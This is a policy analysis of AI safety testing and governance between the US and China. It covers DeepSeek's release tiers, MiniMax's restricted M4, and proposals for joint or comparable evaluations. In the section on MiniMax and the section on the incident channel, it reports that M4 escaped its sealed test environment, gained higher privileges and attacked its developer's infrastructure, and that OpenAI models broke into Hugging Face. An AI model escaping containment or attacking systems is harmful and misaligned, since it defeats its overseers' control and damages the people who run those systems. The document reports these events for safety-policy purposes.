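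DeepSeek's policy allows for outside testers, but no published account of it mentions a requirement to use them before a release. The Concordia evaluation came out more than three months after the date in V4-Pro-0813's name, too late to influence that release, and Concordia is a Chinese organisation. The accounts also don't mention notifying any government, though press reports of a 12-page document could easily leave out such a clause.

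OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, makes a useful comparison because OpenAI also considers what its rivals release.

| Question | DeepSeek, December 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the threshold? | Other companies' models, with a red-line analysis at L2 and L3 | What the model could enable a person to do |
| What if a rival releases a dangerous model? | DeepSeek's own model may drop to a lower tier | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
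| Do outsiders test before release? | No reported requirement | When OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and testers are available |
| Does the company publish results? | A summary with reasons; no promise to publish the full margin analysis | A summary with reasons, which OpenAI may redact |
| Does a government take part? | No reported role | CAISI and UK AISI get early access under separate voluntary agreements |

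OpenAI and DeepSeek promise the public similar information. OpenAI's thresholds are firmer because they don't change when another company launches a model, and OpenAI has to announce any decision to relax its safeguards in response to a rival. A DeepSeek model could change tiers without an announcement. The companies' frameworks differ less on outside testing than their practices do, because OpenAI works with government institutes under separate agreements, and DeepSeek is not known to have similar ones.

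### MiniMax M4

MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of both Chinese and open models on most of the tasks it tested. *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security news report, notes that MiniMax also concedes M4 is well behind the best foreign models. By that description, M4 would probably be L2 under DeepSeek's policy in any risk area where its skills match its general ability.

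MiniMax reported three kinds of dangerous skill from M4's training and evaluation, according to Ma:

- M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks.
- It found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code, without relying on published reports of them.
- It combined several flaws to escape its sealed test environment, gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure.

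MiniMax strengthened its internal defences after the attacks on its infrastructure. Rules that apply only at launch would have come too late, both in this case and in July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

Reports differ on which model broke the encryption. Ma credits M4. Citing the South China Morning Post, AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) reports that MiniMax's head of AI safety credited "an M4 model". But CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes MiniMax's research published on 20 November to a separate internal model called MIM. MIM may be a version of M4, which would reconcile the reports, or M4 may have made similar breaks later.

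The breaks are less alarming than the headlines suggest because they affected designs entered in competitions, including COLM, a winner of the CAESAR encryption contest, and candidates submitted to NIST. MIM also solved 55 of 94 previously unsolved puzzles in a public challenge based on the McEliece encryption system. MiniMax says that none of this breaks mainstream standards such as AES or RSA. The results are easier to check than most claims about dangerous models because the company released papers and code (TechNode, *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code*, 2026). Outsiders can't test MIM itself because it has no public API or weights, though qualified researchers can request access by email.

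### What MiniMax held back

MiniMax weakened M4's ability to carry out cyberattacks in the public version. It plans to offer a "cyber edition" with the full abilities only to security research institutions it approves. Ma specifies that these will be limited in number, compliant and domestic. UK AISI and CAISI would therefore be ineligible, even though testing dangerous skills is their job.

MiniMax will release M4's weights once it has completed internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to do within weeks, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a page in a software directory. 爱范儿's *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report, also says that MiniMax plans to open the model in a few weeks. Most Chinese developers have not promised a third-party evaluation before releasing weights. The evaluation's value will depend on who the evaluators are, whether they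 see the full model, and whether a bad result would stop the release, none of which MiniMax has made public.

It is also unclear whether MiniMax weakened the public version with filters, which would not limit a downloaded copy, or through training, which fine-tuning might partly undo. An evaluator with both editions could fine-tune the public version and measure how much of the cyber edition's capability it regains. A foreign institute can start testing the public version through the API now, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3, but without the cyber edition it won't know what level of capability would count as full recovery.

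The restriction to domestic institutions may be related to Chinese export controls. In October an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had clearance to take their models abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). M4 had not launched then, and a general clearance to sell models overseas might not cover a version with unusually strong attack skills. MiniMax may also have chosen domestic institutions because it can vet a Chinese laboratory more easily than a foreign one, and because handing such a model to a foreign government would be politically risky.

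MiniMax's restrictions are partly good publicity, because a model that is too dangerous to release in full sounds powerful. But customers who want to run or modify M4 on their own machines have to wait, and some may choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public.

M4 will also test DeepSeek's tiers. If MiniMax publishes weights with strong cyber skills, the release may raise the level below which DeepSeek's models count as L1. If the published version really is weaker, the threshold will rise less or not at all, so MiniMax's caution would also keep DeepSeek's rules stricter.

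### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have also "reportedly disclosed new safety restrictions" to curb misuse, but gives no details. The Global Times, the state newspaper that published the article, was arguing that Chinese companies act responsibly. The three companies' actions in their autumn launches are a better guide.

| Company | Flagship | Known measure | Weights |
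|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Removed data meant to strengthen attack skills; added safety training on weapons risks | Not published |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed hacking material from the training data | Published about two weeks after launch |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Promised system cards with the weights | Published 16 days after launch |

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is the strongest restriction of the three, whatever the reason. The company had a commercial motive, because it sells cloud access to the model. It still publishes the weights of much smaller models, and TechNode reported on 4 December that the company had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B. Alibaba has no known rule that ties its choice of which models to release to test results.

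Moonshot's measure is more useful for an open model than any filter. Tencent's is the weakest, because users can learn about a risk from a system card, but the card doesn't reduce it. None of the three developers is known to have published conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights, and Z.ai gave none when it delayed GLM-5.3.

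## Government channels for joint testing, and what stands in the way

Foreign governments have no reported role in DeepSeek's release policy or MiniMax's plans for M4. Governments could still arrange one among themselves, and by December 2026 they had several channels for discussing it. No public record shows that any of these channels has led to a foreign test of an unreleased Chinese model. The US-China dialogue on AI has come closest. An American official said there that he expected the two countries to compare how they test models before release, but he didn't suggest that they exchange the models.

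### Who could organise a joint test

| Body | Who belongs | China's place in it | Does it test models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes from ten founding members | Not a founder, and not known to have joined | Yes, in joint exercises |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks | Chinese body | Its members do |
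| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 founding countries | Founder and host | No known programme |
| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 researchers from 11 countries | Chinese researchers contributed | No, it is a research agenda |

The International Network has the most experience with joint testing. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

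The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first joint exercise in late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. In the second exercise, members tested two more open models in ten languages. In the third, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. The main purpose was to find out whether institutes in different countries get the same result from the same model, and if not, why. Anyone could already download the models in the first two exercises, so those results had no bearing on whether the models were released.

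If China joined the network, Chinese institutes would take part in its work on methods, but membership wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased Chinese models. The network can use Chinese open-weight models in its exercises without China as a member.

CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and two co-authors concluded that year that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did little testing of its own. It does give foreign institutes a clear point of contact with Chinese safety researchers, which they lacked before.

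It is much less clear that CnAISDA could provide a model for testing. Paul Triolo, a contributor to Asia Society's account of the Shanghai conference, considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. But he found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu before deployment, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be inspecting competitors. The internet regulator can delay a launch, but it mostly tests for forbidden content. A foreign government that wanted a joint test of hacking skills would probably need the laboratory for its expertise, the regulator or another ministry for its authority, and the developer for the model.

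WAICO, an intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, has more political weight. Its 29 founders signed the agreement there on 16 July 2026. They reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. The agreement, as Ma summarises it, aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair through international cooperation. The practical offers so far are about access and skills. At the conference that opened on 17 July, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with Southeast Asian and African countries.

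None of this involves testing models, and WAICO could not bring the British and American institutes together with Chinese developers while both countries are outside it. Alvin Wang Graylin, another of the Asia Society contributors, thinks Western countries should take part as observers and help with technical work on evaluation standards. He thinks WAICO is meant to compete with the United Nations' work on AI but that its actual programme would complement it. Several people he met in Shanghai also told him, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That is the most interesting opening for testing he reports, though it came from conversations and no government has adopted it.

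The Singapore Consensus came out of a research conference in Singapore and was published in May 2025. Its contributors included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and prominent Western researchers. It sorts safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after deployment. It also argues that rivals can share some of this work, as competing aircraft makers share safety information, because all of them benefit and none gains much advantage over the others. The contributors did not commit to any testing, but the document shows that Chinese and Western researchers can agree on what needs measuring, which removes one possible excuse for not cooperating.

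### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. President Donald Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it then, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

The first concrete proposal came on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not said whether it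 accepted the idea. The Chinese state news agency's account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal.

Within a week the two presidents had agreed in outline to Bessent's proposal. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is nearly identical as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that it uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither text mentions testing models, defines an incident, or keeps the proposal's reference to national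 security.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) likewise described the dialogue as a place to share testing methods. Only the American side has described model testing as part of the agenda, and only as an exchange of methods, while Xinhua's September list includes nothing similar.

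After the summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They were further apart on civilian rules. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

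There is no public sign that the exchange on testing has happened, or that the dialogue held its November round. On 8 December Ma still described the dialogue as something the two countries had "previously agreed to establish". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Could the incident channel carry a test result?

The incident channel is for things that have gone wrong, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, and MiniMax's M4 attacked its developer's own infrastructure. If "incident" covers events like these, a government could hear about a dangerous model before its release. But if it covers only harm to the other country, the M4 attack probably wouldn't qualify, and the warning would come too late to affect the decision to release the weights.

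Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism can work without trust, as long as both sides recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He expects that designated contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents would reduce the risk of miscalculation. This seems right for a fast-moving cyber attack, which each government might otherwise suspect the other of ordering.

Such channels have a poor record, however. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also pointed out that the plan doesn't involve the private sector, and companies would usually be the first to know of an incident. They would have to tell their own governments before anyone could alert the other side. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries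 in 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### American blacklists

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research helped to modernise China's military. Exporters need a licence to supply Z.ai with American goods or technology. A safety test mostly requires the company to provide a model, which the listing doesn't prohibit. The listing might complicate matters if CAISI wanted to send back software or detailed technical advice.

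The damage to goodwill is probably greater than the legal effect. People at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that lists and export controls were now their main grievance with Washington, ahead of tariffs, and their most common request was to remove companies from the lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against their own designations.

But listing explains only part of the pattern. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments eight months before the Commerce Department listed it, and it is not known to have shared a model with a foreign institute in that time. UK AISI doesn't administer American lists, and no Chinese developer is known to have given it an unreleased model either.

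Graylin proposes a conditional trial in which Washington removes a few non-sensitive companies from the lists and can put them back. Access for evaluators would be an obvious condition, though he doesn't say so explicitly. He takes seriously the objection that the United States would give up real leverage over technology in return for a gesture. The trial would be easier to defend if it set a condition Washington could check, such as delivery of a working model two weeks before its weights became public.

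### Accusations of copying

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

A company in this position has a practical reason to avoid an American evaluator. While testing a model for dangerous skills, the evaluator could also look for signs that it learned from Claude or GPT, and pass them on. Chatham House noted in July that the US government was already threatening to sanction Chinese AI companies over stolen intellectual property, so this evidence could expose the company to sanctions.

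Giving evaluators early access to an open-weight model would add little to the risk that they find traces of distillation, because anyone can look for those once the weights are public. Training data and internal logs would reveal far more, but an agreement could exclude them, since an evaluator doesn't need them to run an exploit test.

The accusations also didn't stop the governments from talking. Bessent made his notification proposal 12 days later, and the presidents agreed to the dialogue that month. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested that distillation could become a subject for future meetings.

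### Fear of exposing weaknesses

A safety report shows which attacks a model can carry out, which prompts get past its safeguards and how far its developer has got. Chinese officials have evidence that Washington might value such information for reasons other than safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials recommended the talks because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

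How much a test would reveal to a foreign institute depends on what the developer plans to do with the model. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the institute gets access only a couple of weeks before everyone else. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, so an evaluator given them would have access that no other outsider has. MiniMax's "cyber edition" of M4 is more sensitive because a foreign government could use it as a weapon as well as test it. MiniMax offers it only to domestic institutions, which is the clearest evidence that this concern affects what Chinese developers do, although the company has not given its reasons.

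Americans have the same concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", in an essay that also called for a slowdown on safety grounds. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither man seems likely to approve sending an unreleased American model to Shanghai. A fully reciprocal exchange of models is therefore unrealistic for now, and Beijing would find it difficult to accept a one-sided exchange.

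The Shenzhen understanding concerns who decides on military action, so it doesn't stop either military from studying a model it received for a safety test.

### Chinese rules on data and secrets

China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. CAISI and UK AISI are neither, so this rule doesn't obviously apply to them. China's state secrets law poses a vaguer risk, because officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret, and a company may not know in advance whether a model's hacking abilities would qualify.

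Chinese export controls could become the more serious barrier. Graylin cites reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Such a rule would cover the models a foreign institute would need to test before release.

So far the law appears to create uncertainty rather than ban sharing models abroad. Chinese companies make model weights available worldwide whenever they publish them, and heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop. DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly had clearance in October to offer models abroad. No Chinese developer is known to have asked permission to share a model with a foreign institute and been refused. But a company that isn't sure whether it needs permission can avoid the question by not sharing anything, and it has had little reason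 to share.

Beijing could remove most of this uncertainty with a short written exemption for safety testing. Its willingness to issue one would also indicate its intentions better than another declaration would.

### Is CAISI neutral enough?

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is part of the Commerce Department, which also maintains the Entity List and controls exports of AI chips. A Chinese developer that sent CAISI a model would therefore be giving it to the department that decides which chips the developer can buy. On 16 November, two days before the summit in Shenzhen began, the department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips again, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the strains on relations after the summit.

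CAISI's measurements have held up reasonably well, and its score for GLM-5.3 was close to Z.ai's own. A Chinese company could accept the measurements and still worry about what the department would do with an unfavourable result. CAISI's reports also measure how often models repeat Communist Party narratives, a subject a Chinese company can hardly discuss freely with a foreign government.

A formal barrier between CAISI's evaluators and the officials who handle export controls might help, if Chinese companies trusted it. The British case suggests that it wouldn't be enough, since UK AISI has no power over chip exports and still has no known Chinese partner.

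A lack of incentives for Chinese developers may matter more than any of these obstacles. American developers that work with the institutes get help with their safeguards and a good relationship with a government that regulates them and buys from them. A Chinese developer would get a report that its critics could quote in the United States, which in July was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models.

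### Testing without cooperation, or in a third country

Some analysts would assess Chinese models without waiting for Beijing's agreement or a developer's help. The Center for a New American Security proposes treating major Chinese releases as a matter of national security and assessing them within 72 hours. Companies and network defenders have to decide quickly whether a new model is a threat, so an imperfect early assessment is more useful to them than a thorough one a month later.

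A rapid assessment comes too late when a developer publishes a model's weights on launch day. It might also make cooperation less likely, since a developer that expects a critical report within three days has little reason to supply material for it. This matters little while nobody is cooperating. If a Chinese company did offer early access, the US government could give it more time and a chance to respond before publication.

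A Chatham House comment favours Britain building on UK AISI's technical reputation. It argues that a model's origin is a poor guide to how to govern it, and advises Britain not to copy an American ban on Chinese models. British startups depend on cheap open models, and an estimate from the investment firm A16Z suggests that about 80% of startups using open models rely on Chinese ones.

A plan for testing unreleased Chinese models in Britain follows naturally from the comment's argument, though the comment doesn't set one out. A developer could put the weights on secure servers in a third country, where the local institute would run an agreed set of tests. The institute would give the developer the full results, publish a summary and delete the weights. The developer would control what left the servers, apart from the summary.

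Britain's close ties to the United States make joint testing with Chinese developers difficult. UK AISI shares research and access to models with CAISI, so a Chinese developer would want a written guarantee that UK AISI would not share the raw results with the United States. The US government might then ask why its closest partner was withholding information about a cyber threat, and UK AISI has more to lose from a quarrel with its American partners than from having no Chinese ones.

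Singapore might be easier for Beijing to accept. It has a safety institute, belongs to the International Network and has already hosted Chinese and Western researchers. It has less experience than Britain of testing frontier models for dangerous skills, though British staff or software could partly make up for that.

### Whether "security" is a pretext

Ma quotes Chinese experts who agree that AI safety risks deserve serious attention but object to using "security" to justify technological blockades and cement American dominance. They think real cooperation requires equality and mutual trust. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that if the United States cared about safety, it would allow Chinese laboratories more computing power.

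American officials have given this view some support. The administration tightened chip controls the week of the Shenzhen summit, and a few days later Bessent presented American superiority as a safety measure. The commerce secretary introduced CAISI's first report on DeepSeek as proof that American AI dominates, which made the test look like promotion.

The argument does not show that the risks are invented. Japan's institute and the security firm Irregular also found strong attack skills in GLM-5.3, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of them. American models undergo the same kinds of tests and often get worse publicity, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face break-in. More chips would not necessarily lead to more testing, because Chinese developers could use them to train larger models. Only a commitment to use some of the chips for evaluation would answer that concern.

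Each side may therefore be right about the other's motives, and both could still benefit from knowing what the models can do. Graylin advises leaving out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, because Chinese regulators are unlikely to respond to them, and starting with criminals who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. This would probably make an agreement easier to reach, but it would leave out loss of control, which is one of the four risks in DeepSeek's own policy.

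### Sharing methods without sharing models

Bessent's phrase about best practices points to the least demanding form of cooperation, in which each country tests its own models using compatible methods. Zhou Bowen's suggestion that countries recognise each other's evaluation results depends on the same idea. The World Internet Conference report, which a Cambridge researcher co-led with two Chinese colleagues, calls on countries to coordinate evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Speakers at a session in Shanghai proposed shared test suites and a common vocabulary for incidents. Their precedent was the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which the American and Soviet navies followed while remaining enemies.

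For hacking skills, it could work roughly like this:

1. The institutes agree on what to measure, for example whether a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working exploit.
2. They fix the conditions, including the agent software, the number of attempts, the token limit and the scoring.
3. Both run the test on a model that both can download, and look for the cause of any difference.
4. Each institute then tests its own country's unreleased models at home.
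5. They exchange scores, or only a notice that a model has passed an agreed threshold.

Without the third step, a trial on a shared model, two governments could mistake a software fault for a real difference in how dangerous the models are, or suspect each other of cheating. In the Japanese institute's first run, a few wrong settings were enough to make GLM-5.3 look almost harmless.

Sharing the test questions is harder than sharing the test conditions. A developer can train a model on the questions, which spoils the test and, for hacking tasks, may also make the model more dangerous. A good test of biological skills can contain information that nobody should circulate. The institutes could instead each write private questions to the same specification, but this makes the scores less precise.

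Suppose a model solves half of all such tasks, and each institute tests it on 41 tasks of its own, the number in ExploitBench. Chance alone could separate the two scores by up to about 22 percentage points, using a standard 95% margin. If one institute understated the model's skill by 15 points, the other would have no good grounds to object, because the gap could be due to chance. With 400 tasks each, the margin falls to about 7 points, provided the two sets are equally difficult. Writing 400 realistic hacking tasks is a lot of work, but much easier than persuading two governments to exchange models.

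Even if two countries agreed on a precise test method, neither could be sure the other had used it honestly. An institute could test a weaker version of the model, make little effort to bring out its full ability, or report only the good results. The other side would also miss any problem that the agreed test missed, although catching such problems is one of the main reasons to have a second evaluator. And a foreign institute that learned of a high score would have no say in whether the developer released the model.

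Open weights would let outsiders check part of this. Before launch, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the weights were public, anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that the institute had tested the same weights. A foreign institute could then repeat the test and compare scores. This wouldn't prevent a dangerous release, but an institute that reported a false result would know that others could expose it within weeks.

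The same check wouldn't work for most leading American models, because their weights are private. A Chinese institute could test them only through an API, with the developer's filters in place, and would have to take CAISI's results largely on trust. Beijing could reasonably object that Chinese developers were easier to inspect because they had released their weights. A first exchange could avoid this dispute by using one open model from each country, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which both countries' institutes can already download.
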